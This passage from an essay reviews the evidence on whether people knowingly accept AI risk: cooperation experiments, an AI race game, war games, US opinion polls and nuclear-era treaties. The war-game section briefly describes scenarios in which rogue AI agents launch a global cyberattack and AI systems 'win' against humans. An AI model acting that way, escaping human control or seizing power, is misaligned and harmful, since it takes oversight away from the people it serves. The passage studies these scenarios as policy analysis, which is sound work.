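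The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published the best-known of these games in 2008. Six students start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120 by the end, the players keep whatever they have left. If the fund falls short, they lose all their remaining money with a probability they knew from the start.

Ten groups played at each of three probabilities of loss. Five groups reached the target when the probability was 90%, one did at 50%, and none did at 10%. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018), which repeats the 90% version, notes that only about half of the groups succeeded even at that level of risk.

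The failures at 10% and at 90% have different causes. If a group shares the burden equally, each member gives €20 and keeps €20. If nobody gives anything, each member can expect to keep €36 when the chance of loss is 10%, €20 when it is 50%, and €4 when it is 90%. Sharing the burden is therefore better than giving nothing only when the risk is above 50%. At a 10% risk, players who fully understood the game would gamble, which is informed acceptance of risk. At 90%, every member of the five failed groups would have done better in a group that succeeded. They were in a trust dilemma, because a player should give €20 if the other five will, but nothing if they won't.

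Experimenters can use this game to test whether people accept a risk when the expected gain outweighs the expected loss. But they decide in advance how much a player gains by gambling, and with AI that gain is what people disagree about most, so the game can't show whether superintelligence is worth the risk. Nearly all such games have the same limitation, so they are mainly evidence about failures to cooperate.

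A later experiment by Milinski's team gives some support to Grace's argument about harms that fall mostly on others. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* reports that players cooperated less when the reward for success came weeks later, and less still when it benefited future generations.

### Promises between rich and poor

Milinski's players were equally rich and could not talk to each other. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues changed both conditions. They recruited 240 students, again in groups of six, and set the chance of loss at 50%.

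A computer set everyone's contributions for the first three rounds. In half of the groups it took €2 a round from each player. In the others it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, so three entered the fourth round with €28 and three with €40. Half of the groups of each kind could also make nonbinding pledges, once before the fourth round and once after the seventh.

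| Groups that reached the target | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal wealth | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal wealth | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With so few groups, luck could explain some of these differences. If pledges had no effect on the unequal groups, an increase as large as the one from two to six would still occur about 9% of the time.

Inequality made it harder to agree on who should pay. If everyone gave the same amount from the fourth round on, a rich player would end with €26, compared with an expected €20 from gambling. A poor player could expect €14 either way, and so had no financial reason to accept equal payments. The rich had to offer better terms. They did so in the successful groups, where rich and poor members each gave about €20 in total. In the unequal groups that failed, the poor gave about €18 each and the rich about €13, so these groups gave €93 on average and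 got no protection.

Tavoni and colleagues also asked the players whether the rich should contribute more, and 90% of the poor agreed but only 62% of the rich did. States with unequal AI industries could easily disagree in the same way about who should give up what. The results suggest that an early and visible concession from the stronger side can help. In the first round in which players could choose how much to give, the rich gave €3.17 on average in groups that later succeeded and €2.06 in groups that failed.

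A head start may help too. Half of Tavoni's equal groups without pledges succeeded, compared with one in ten of Milinski's groups at the same risk. By the time Tavoni's players made their first choice, the computer had paid €6 for each of them, so paying the rest of a fair share left €20, compared with an expected €17 from paying nothing more. Small early measures on AI could improve the odds of an adequate agreement in the same way, if they count towards it and governments can't reverse them.

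*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) describes an experiment in which players did better when they could tell each other how they felt and what they expected to happen. The gain came from cooperative players, who kept contributing for longer when their group had fallen behind. Committed free riders ignored the messages.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

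The players in these games knew exactly how much they had to pay to be safe. With AI, nobody knows how capable a system must be before it can escape control, and people also disagree about how bad that would be. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested these two kinds of uncertainty separately. (Barrett also developed the theory of self-enforcing treaties discussed earlier.)

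In the experiment, 400 students played in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 poker chips, of which the first ten cost €0.10 each and the rest cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. Before contributing, the players each proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding. They weren't told that the game had anything to do with the climate.

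Eight of ten groups reached the threshold when they knew it was 150 chips. All ten reached it when they knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. None of the ten groups avoided the loss when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and neither did any of the ten that were uncertain about both the threshold and the loss. The groups that knew the threshold gave more than 150 chips on average, and the others gave fewer than 80.

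The incentives explain most of this. Suppose the threshold is 150 and everyone else gives 15 chips. A player who gives nothing saves €6, but forgoes €0.75 in payments for chips and triggers the €15 loss. A player who expects the others to give their share therefore does better by giving too, so the players only have to coordinate.

If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the €0.05 payment, a chip that costs €1 returns €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group. The group does best by buying all 200 chips, but each member does better by leaving the buying to others. The players are back in a prisoner's dilemma, even though they know that doing too little will bring a catastrophe.

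The students in this dilemma still said they would cooperate. With an uncertain threshold, they proposed targets averaging about 166 chips, higher than the other groups' targets, and pledged nearly 16 chips each. But 82% then gave less than they had pledged, as did 75% when both the threshold and the loss were uncertain. With a known threshold, 98% gave at least what they had pledged. Governments that announce ambitious goals for AI safety and then do much less may be responding to the same incentives, without having lied about their concern.

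Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no difference here partly because even the smallest possible loss, €10, was more than a player could gain by cheating. With AI, some serious observers think there may be no disaster at all, and anyone who thinks that likely has less reason to cooperate. This result therefore doesn't show that disagreement about the severity of the danger is harmless.

### How precise a warning has to be

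If uncertainty about the threshold destroys cooperation, better science might restore it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* by narrowing the range of possible thresholds while keeping the average at 150 chips.

Their theory predicts that cooperation can hold as long as the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155 chips, each chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer, more than the €1 the chip costs. If it lies between 140 and 160, each chip lowers the chance by only five points, which is worth €0.80 to the buyer.

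| Possible thresholds | Groups that made themselves completely safe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 version gave themselves at least a 30% chance of escape. With a range of 140 to 160, every group suffered the catastrophe. (The results for 150 and for 100 to 200 match those of 2012, so they appear to come from the same games and shouldn't count as a replication.)

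This result is discouraging for people who hope that warnings will lead to agreements. Research that narrowed the range from 100 chips to 20 would remove four-fifths of the uncertainty, but the players would still fail to avoid the danger. No forecast of AI's dangers is anywhere near that precise. Barrett and Dannenberg add that early warnings may come too late for people to do much in response.

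*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than groups facing none. Telling people that a dangerous threshold exists can therefore increase cooperation, even if not by enough.

An AI treaty could also set its own threshold, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does by limiting training. But a state that slightly exceeds a negotiated limit doesn't automatically suffer a disaster, so the other members have to punish it. Barrett and Dannenberg reach a similar conclusion about the climate and suggest measures such as trade restrictions against countries that stay outside a treaty.

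Governments could do better or worse than these students. The students saw everyone's contributions at the end, while states can hide research. The students all had the same number of chips and couldn't force one another to contribute, whereas powerful governments can negotiate for years, send inspectors and punish cheats. People might also take more care with their lives than with €15, although the incentive to leave the work to others doesn't depend on the size of the stakes. The largest difference is that a group could make up for a member who gave too little, but nobody could make up for a state that built an uncontrollable superintelligence.

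### Racing for a prize

In the games described so far, no player gains from another's loss. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) gave each player a rival in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online, paired them and asked each to play a company in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 338 players.

In every round, both players choose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moves a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moves them one and a half steps and immediately earns more points. The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who has made unsafe choices may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback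 rises with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version.

The table below works out what the rules imply for a race of nine rounds, the average length.

| A player's expected points | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always choose unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Chooses unsafe once, rival never does | 109 | 103 | 99 |
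| Never chooses unsafe, rival does once | 9 | 9 | 9 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so a pair that understood the danger might well accept it. At 60% and 90%, both players would much prefer a safe race. But one unsafe round is enough to beat a careful rival and adds little danger, so the temptation to play one is strong even when the maximum risk is very high.

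From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. With a maximum risk of 90%, two players who both chose unsafe development in the same five of nine rounds could expect 32 points each, compared with 59 if both had chosen safe development in every round.

Fernández Domingos and Han originally planned to compare only the 60% and 90% versions, and expected players to be more careful when the danger was greater. Neither the level of danger nor a player's general willingness to gamble, which they had measured beforehand, made a measurable difference. They added the 10% version later, with a rather different mix of nationalities, so its higher figure is weaker evidence that risk matters.

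The rival's previous choice seemed to matter more. In the main analysis, an unsafe choice by the rival roughly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe development in the next round. The effect was smaller in an analysis the researchers had planned in advance. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind were clearly more likely to take risks only after rounds in which both players had chosen safe development, and only in some versions of the analysis.

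This fits the pessimistic race models, in which danger alone does little to restrain competitors. But the setback hurt only the winner who had taken the risks, whereas a loss of control over superintelligence would hurt everyone. Careful players were safe from a rival's recklessness, which should have made caution more attractive than in a real race. However, the players could see each other's moves but couldn't negotiate or make promises. The experiment is therefore evidence about how people race without an agreement, and it didn't test whether they would have kept one.

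### War games about AI

War games use experts instead of students, and a story that responds to their decisions instead of simple rules. The best-known war game about AI is Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise in which teams play the United States, China and the leading AI companies. Its facilitators had run 43 games by 2024. International agreements came up repeatedly, as did doubts about whether they would last. These are the facilitators' own observations, and the players and events differed each time, so we can't reliably estimate a rate of cooperation from them.

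TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes one game, played in Paris by 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and the simulated world soon came close to a confrontation between nuclear powers.

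The players chose the export ban themselves, which is some evidence about how experienced people behave in a race. But the moderator introduced the danger of invasion. A different moderator might have decided that the ban would lead China to negotiate, and the same choice would then have looked like good diplomacy.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, from the research organisation RAND, describes an exercise in which participants act as the American president's senior national security advisers and respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Over four runs, participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI acting on its own. Many people expect a warning shot like this to bring governments together, but even a disaster that frightened every government could divide them if they couldn't agree on who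 had caused it.

In another of these exercises, participants discussed how the United States should respond to the development of AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that participants who thought the first to have AGI would gain an advantage recommended a more aggressive response. That response would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. This agrees with the race models in which a larger prize cancels the effect of greater danger.

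All the participants in these exercises advise one government, so the exercises can't test whether two governments would reach a deal. They are better suited to showing what officials might want before negotiations begin. They come closer than the laboratory games to testing informed acceptance, because participants judge for themselves how valuable the technology is. But the advice they give in an afternoon's exercise won't affect their own wealth or how long they live.

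Two games of another tabletop exercise, from the AI Futures series, differed in which government was alarmed. In one, a competent American government that took the danger very seriously led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China had the competent, alarmed government, and the AI systems won easily. China had much less leverage than the United States, and the other players did what they expected their real counterparts would do. If those expectations are right, a warning that convinced only the Chinese government would achieve far less than one that convinced the American government. But two games are a very small sample, and the players had to guess how unalarmed governments and companies would respond to an alarmed China, which is the thing we would most want to learn from such a game.

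## What people who know of the risk say they want

In the laboratory games, experimenters decided how much a player could gain by gambling. Surveys let respondents judge the benefits themselves, so they can test more directly whether people who know of the danger from AI think the benefits are worth it. The answers are harder to interpret than they seem, as researchers found when they studied older technologies.

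The engineer Chauncey Starr (1969), in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, tried to use the risks people already run to infer which risks they accept. He assumed that a society arrives at an acceptable balance between benefits and deaths by trial, error and correction. According to Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria*, the method compares deaths per person per hour of exposure with the average yearly benefit per person. People seemed to accept risks about 1,000 times higher when they chose them, as skiers do, than when they had no choice.

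Superintelligence would expose almost everyone to a risk they did not choose. By Starr's ratio, people tolerate an imposed risk only if it is about a thousandth of the risk they would take voluntarily, so someone who would accept a 10% risk of death in return for a longer life would tolerate only 0.01% if a company imposed it on them. The ratio comes from small everyday risks and can't be applied literally to extinction, but it suggests that the maximum acceptable risks economists calculate may be too high for a danger that others impose. A society also can't find an acceptable risk of extinction by trial and error.

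In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and what level of risk would be acceptable for each. The members generally thought current risks were too high, which counts against Starr's assumption that people have accepted the risks they live with. But they would accept higher risks where they saw greater benefits.

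Alhakami and Slovic (1994) found that people who thought a technology was highly beneficial tended to think its risks were low, and vice versa. They linked this to whether a person liked the technology overall. If the same is true of AI, few people will believe both that the danger is great and that the benefits are greater still, as informed acceptance requires.

### Majorities for slowing down

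The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and only 8% said it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while just under half said the same about competing with China (Fortune, 2026, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*). In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that almost the same share, 63%, thought AI was advancing too quickly.

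CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they were optimistic about scientific advances.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 30% said American AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down.

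These figures limit how common informed acceptance can be. Only 23% of respondents gave some other answer or none. Even if all of them were concerned about human survival, they would make up less than a third of those concerned. At least half of all respondents must have both been concerned and wanted AI companies to slow down or stop.

However, people who want to slow down may still accept some risk. They may want superintelligence eventually and expect safety research to make it less dangerous, like the people in Bostrom's model who do best by waiting a few years before they launch. Even the 30% who chose to stop chose a pause that could end. The polls are good evidence that most Americans reject the present speed of AI development, but much weaker evidence that they would reject the technology while some danger remained.

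### Other reasons to want a slowdown

People may also want AI to slow down for reasons that have little to do with extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, has repeatedly surveyed about 300 Americans, asking them to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts people as aware of the risk from AI if they mention AI, robots or computers without prompting. The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. Otto, who reports the results, calls the method rough and says that some participants did not take the questions seriously. Chance could explain the increase from 12% to 15%, but not the whole rise.

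Many Americans supported slowing AI even when few saw it as the most likely cause of human extinction. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) surveyed 2,444 adults in April 2023 and estimated that 51% of Americans would support a pause on some AI research and 25% would oppose it. Only 4% thought AI was the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% chose nuclear war.

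General unease about AI has also not risen in step with awareness of extinction risk. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked Americans how they feel about the increased use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and was still 52% in June 2026. Unprompted awareness of extinction risk roughly doubled between 2023 and 2026.

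In the AP-NORC poll, about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. A government could therefore satisfy many of these voters by helping displaced workers and passing laws against misuse, without restricting the race to superintelligence.

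Fear of extinction seems to increase support for restraint. Elsey and Moss found that people who thought extinction within 50 years more likely were also more likely to support a pause. People who expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause. Many of these opponents probably thought the danger was small, as Alhakami and Slovic's work suggests, so they had not knowingly accepted a large risk.

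In the race models, a warning can fail to produce an agreement because it makes the prize look as large as the danger. But if people judge technologies by whether they like them, frightening news could also make voters think less of the benefits, which gives some hope that warnings could lead to agreements. Military planners might respond to the same news by thinking more of the benefits.

### Putting a price on caution

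Caution is easy to favour when it seems to have no downside, so some pollsters have included a downside in the question. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports on a Fox News survey of 1,001 registered voters. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a survey of 2,702 voters by the polling company Change Research. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked people about the speed of AI development before and after they considered the threat of China leading the world in AI.

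| Poll | What people had to weigh | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Balara, December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | Majority for stricter rules |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% for, 9% against |
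| America's New Majority Project, after considering China | Limits on AI, or development as fast as possible | 50% limits, 33% as fast as possible |

In the last poll, the share of people who wanted development to go as fast as possible rose from 19% to 33% after they considered China. That is a large rise for a single prompt, and a political campaign could repeat the message for months. Even after the prompt, half wanted limits.

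The people who changed their minds are poor examples of informed acceptance. They wanted more speed because of China, so many of them might welcome a treaty that restrained China too. The 19% who wanted maximum speed from the start are better examples, at least if they believed in the danger.

Many Americans want their country to be careful with AI and also to lead in developing it. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in a June survey of 3,488 adults, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too important or not at all important. According to Swartz, majorities of voters in March 2025 supported both stricter rules and keeping the American lead. An agreement that slowed the United States and its rival equally could give these people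 both, while a unilateral pause would force them to choose.

These questions don't mention that slowing AI could delay medical advances, which is the drawback that matters most for informed acceptance. In the calculations by Jones and Bostrom, people accept large risks mainly because they expect to live much longer. Someone willing to let China take the lead might hesitate if the question mentioned a delayed cure for a parent's dementia.

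Opinions about the benefits also seem unsettled. Elsey and Moss estimated that 48% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, but they note that only 9% had said so in a Monmouth University poll three months earlier, in January 2023. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves and had offered fewer answer options, but Elsey and Moss were not sure what caused the difference. If a change of wording can have such a large effect, a question about superintelligence and medicine might get very different answers from the ones in the table.

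### A likely catastrophe that few voters put first

The low priority voters give AI is perhaps the best survey evidence that people who know of the danger can tolerate it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents, and more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, expected extinction but put two other issues first.

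Voters who don't name AI as an issue may still care about it, because they have less reason to name an issue if they see no difference between the parties on it. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans.

People may also feel powerless. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development. But half expected companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, and very few thought it would never exist. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Such resignation looks like acceptance from outside, but a resigned person might gladly support a treaty.

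People have previously given high estimates of the risk while reporting little worry. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,407 American adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15% and the average was 26%, though the most common answer was about 1%. Yet an estimated 68% of Americans worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects in daily life.

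People may not have meant their answers literally. In the survey two months earlier, only 22% thought extinction within 50 years was at least moderately likely, and Rethink Priorities warns that people who give a percentage may not understand what it implies. If they did mean their answers, many of them were calm about a risk that a moderately risk-averse planner in Jones's model would refuse to take for wealth alone.

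When voters give an issue low priority, for whatever reason, a government can more easily ignore what they want because the issue changes few votes. But that priority can change quickly. Jain points out that until the Supreme Court's 2022 decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, polls did not show how much overturning it would hurt Republicans.

### Using AI while worrying about it

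Many people who say they fear AI also use it. In the Fox News survey, 48% of voters used AI at least monthly, up six points from June 2025, and 63% were extremely or very worried about it, up seven points from two years earlier. YouGov (2026) found in February that 63% of Americans had used AI, though only 23% used it regularly, and that 58% had little or no trust in it. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* describes an Ipsos poll in which 63% said that AI products made them nervous and the same share expected to use AI tools more in future.

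People can reasonably use chatbots and also vote for a law that restricts the companies that make them, just as drivers can support stricter limits on exhaust fumes. Each user, like Grace's client who hires the cheap AI lawyer, adds almost nothing to the danger. Chatbot use looks like acceptance of the risk only if, as Starr assumed, behaviour reveals which risks people accept.

People resist AI more when it would impose an obvious cost on them. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports that only 12% of people in one poll would support a data centre if it raised monthly energy prices by $50. Opposition like this could slow AI development without a safety agreement, but cheaper electricity could remove that opposition.

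### What more information might change

The people in these polls have heard of the danger, but few have studied it. The best test of informed acceptance would be to give randomly chosen people good information about the danger and the benefits, then compare their answers with those of people who had not received it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard University, but people who attend such events are unusual. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was already 50.5% before the event.

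AI researchers know much more about the technology and give lower estimates. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 of them answered a similar question, with a median of 5% and an average of 16.2%. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) also found that American voters thought large-scale harms from AI were more likely than experts did. Learning more might therefore reduce some people's fear, although researchers' careers also depend on AI.

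Those researchers provide some of the best evidence that individuals knowingly accept the risk. Half of them put the chance of a permanent catastrophe at 5% or more, and most presumably went on working in the field. But like chatbot users, each may have thought that leaving would make no difference, or that their own work was harmless. Their choices don't show that they would approve the same risk for everyone.

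Familiarity with AI may also make people value it more. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 Americans in spring 2025. People who said they knew AI applications better thought American leadership in AI was more important, even after controlling for age, sex and education. They were no more worried than others about China leading, so RAND suggests that many want American strength in AI for the opportunities it offers. This fits informed acceptance of risk better than fear of a rival. But RAND asked about familiarity with products such as ChatGPT and self-driving cars, and a person can know those well without having thought about losing control of a superintelligence.

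*Support for AI Development* (2024) found that people who were more willing to take risks in general were also more supportive of developing AI further. Each extra point on a 0-to-10 scale of willingness to take risks went with about 0.2 points more support. Some of these people may see AI as a good gamble, as the decision models predict for people who are less averse to risk. Others may think AI is less dangerous, and the correlation cannot distinguish the two groups.

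The decision models also predict that older people should want superintelligence sooner, because they have fewer years to lose. Recent polls show a similar pattern. In the Fox News survey, voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to favour a slower pace, and in Pew's June survey only 26% of adults under 30 thought American leadership was extremely or very important, against 56% of those 65 and over. But in April 2023 Elsey and Moss found that the oldest Americans were the most supportive of a pause. Older people's remaining years can hardly have changed enough since then to explain the difference, so young people's worries about jobs, or the wording of the questions, seem more likely causes.

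### If the choice were theirs

None of these polls gave people a probability of catastrophe and a particular benefit, then asked whether they would go ahead. In the questionnaire in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), people rate how strongly they agree with statements supporting a ban on AI that is smarter than humans and a global ban on data centres large enough to train it. The statements don't mention what people might lose under a ban.

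A more useful survey would tell people that a safe superintelligence would double their remaining years, but that building it now would carry a 10% risk of killing everyone. If research removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting ten years would reduce the risk to about 3.5%. People could choose to build now, build in ten years or never build. Half of them could answer assuming that China would build superintelligence anyway, and the other half assuming that an enforceable treaty bound both China and their own country. Anyone who would build now even under the treaty would be accepting the risk for the benefits, not just because China would build it anyway. If many more people chose to build now when China was unrestrained, that would be evidence of bargaining failure.

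Even then, survey respondents would not have to live with their answers. Most of Barrett and Dannenberg's students broke their pledges when the threshold was very uncertain, and voters who favour a slowdown in a survey might change their minds if the slowdown began to affect their pensions, or if a relative was waiting for a new treatment. They might instead become more cautious if they believed their own vote would decide whether everyone lived.

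Most of this evidence also comes from Americans, and an agreement would need China too. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Online surveys in China mainly reach more urban and educated people, and this one asked about products rather than superintelligence. Given what Alhakami and Slovic found, people who see so much benefit in AI may also think it is fairly safe. If so, learning of the danger could change Chinese opinion considerably, whereas people who already knew of the danger and wanted AI anyway would have less reason to change their minds.

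## When alarm about a technology led to agreements

History provides some evidence of what governments do once a technology frightens them, which surveys can't measure. The table compares four attempts to control a dangerous technology by treaty.

| | Main fear | Result | How countries could check | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Atomic war and an arms race | No agreement | International ownership of mines and plants, plus inspections (proposed) | Both powers wanted the bomb, and neither would give up its advantage first |
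| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Fallout, and nuclear war | Ban on all but underground tests | Detection from a distance | A dispute over inspectors ruled out a complete ban |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Germ warfare | Complete ban | No inspectors | The Soviet Union cheated in secret |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Damage to the ozone layer | Phase-out of the chemicals responsible | National reports and trade controls | Affordable substitutes and trade penalties |

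### Two powers that both wanted the bomb

The physicist Niels Bohr foresaw an atomic arms race before anyone had built a bomb. In 1944 he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union about international control. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), his appeal mainly led Roosevelt to wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. After Hiroshima the danger was public knowledge. Many people expected any future major war to destroy cities and kill millions, and ideas that would normally have seemed naive became official policy.

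In March 1946, an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could help make a bomb. The committee's experts, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspections alone would not be enough. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no state would have a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

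Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, added a requirement that violators be punished swiftly, with no country able to veto the punishment. The Soviet Union would have to submit to a survey of its resources at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would destroy all atomic weapons within three months, though only the United States had any, and discuss how to enforce the ban afterwards.

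Whichever order they chose, one side would have to give up an advantage and then rely on the other's promise, which is a commitment problem. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, observed that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards: American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium deposits. Baruch's plan would have made it give up both before the United States decided whether to proceed. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect because the Soviet Union could block the plan with its veto in the Security Council.

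Neither the American nor the Soviet government seems to have dreaded a nuclear arms race very much, so their failure to agree on international control of nuclear weapons was probably not purely a bargaining failure. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Zaidi and Dafoe find little sign that he feared either the weapon or a race. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. In 1948, the year before the first Soviet bomb test, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, dismissed Soviet industry as crude, writing that it used axle grease where American industry used fine lubricating oils.

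It is unclear whether any deal existed that both governments would have preferred to an arms race. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. An enforceable treaty might have changed Stalin's mind if he wanted the bomb because Truman would keep his, but if he wanted it whatever Truman did, he was accepting the risk of a race.

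The American and Soviet governments' public statements in 1946 don't show whether either wanted international control of atomic energy. In October, a Soviet diplomat privately told an aide to Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that the next month the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed adding international inspection to the Soviet position because the Americans were attacking it for lacking any, and that Stalin agreed two days later. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the Americans, too, were negotiating only for propaganda.

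Alarm also led some people to favour war over a treaty. Several American generals and journalists wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb, and even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher known for his pacifism, called on the United States to threaten the Soviets. Katzke and Futerman expect the same danger from a race to superintelligence.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy could have saved the plan, because it faced so many obstacles. But they list much greater concern about an arms race as one of the few changes that might have saved it. The leaders who mattered were not very frightened, so the case is poor evidence that frightened leaders can't agree.

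A weaker scheme followed in the 1950s, when the United States offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that promised not to build weapons. Stafford and Trager treat this sort of exchange as a model for sharing AI. But Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, points out that some recipients, including India and Pakistan, later used the help to start weapons programmes.

### A ban on the tests that everyone could see

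Nuclear tests soon caused alarm too. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958 (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). In 1954, fallout from the American Bravo test reached a Japanese fishing boat, and radiation contributed to the death of a crew member. The US Atomic Energy Commission denied that testing harmed anyone's health, though its own studies had raised questions about radioactive strontium in food.

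In 1958 scientists from the Western and Soviet blocs agreed that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric nuclear explosions as small as one kiloton, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn and began to negotiate a complete ban. They argued for more than four years over whether inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors, as the Americans wanted. The voluntary pause ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin.

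By the end of 1962 the two sides were close on the number of inspections. The Americans had once wanted 20 a year, but Kennedy was now willing to consider five or six, and Khrushchev suggested he might allow two or three. They still failed to agree. Khrushchev explained in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". As the theory of the transparency trade-off predicts, he had a reason to keep them out even if he never meant to cheat.

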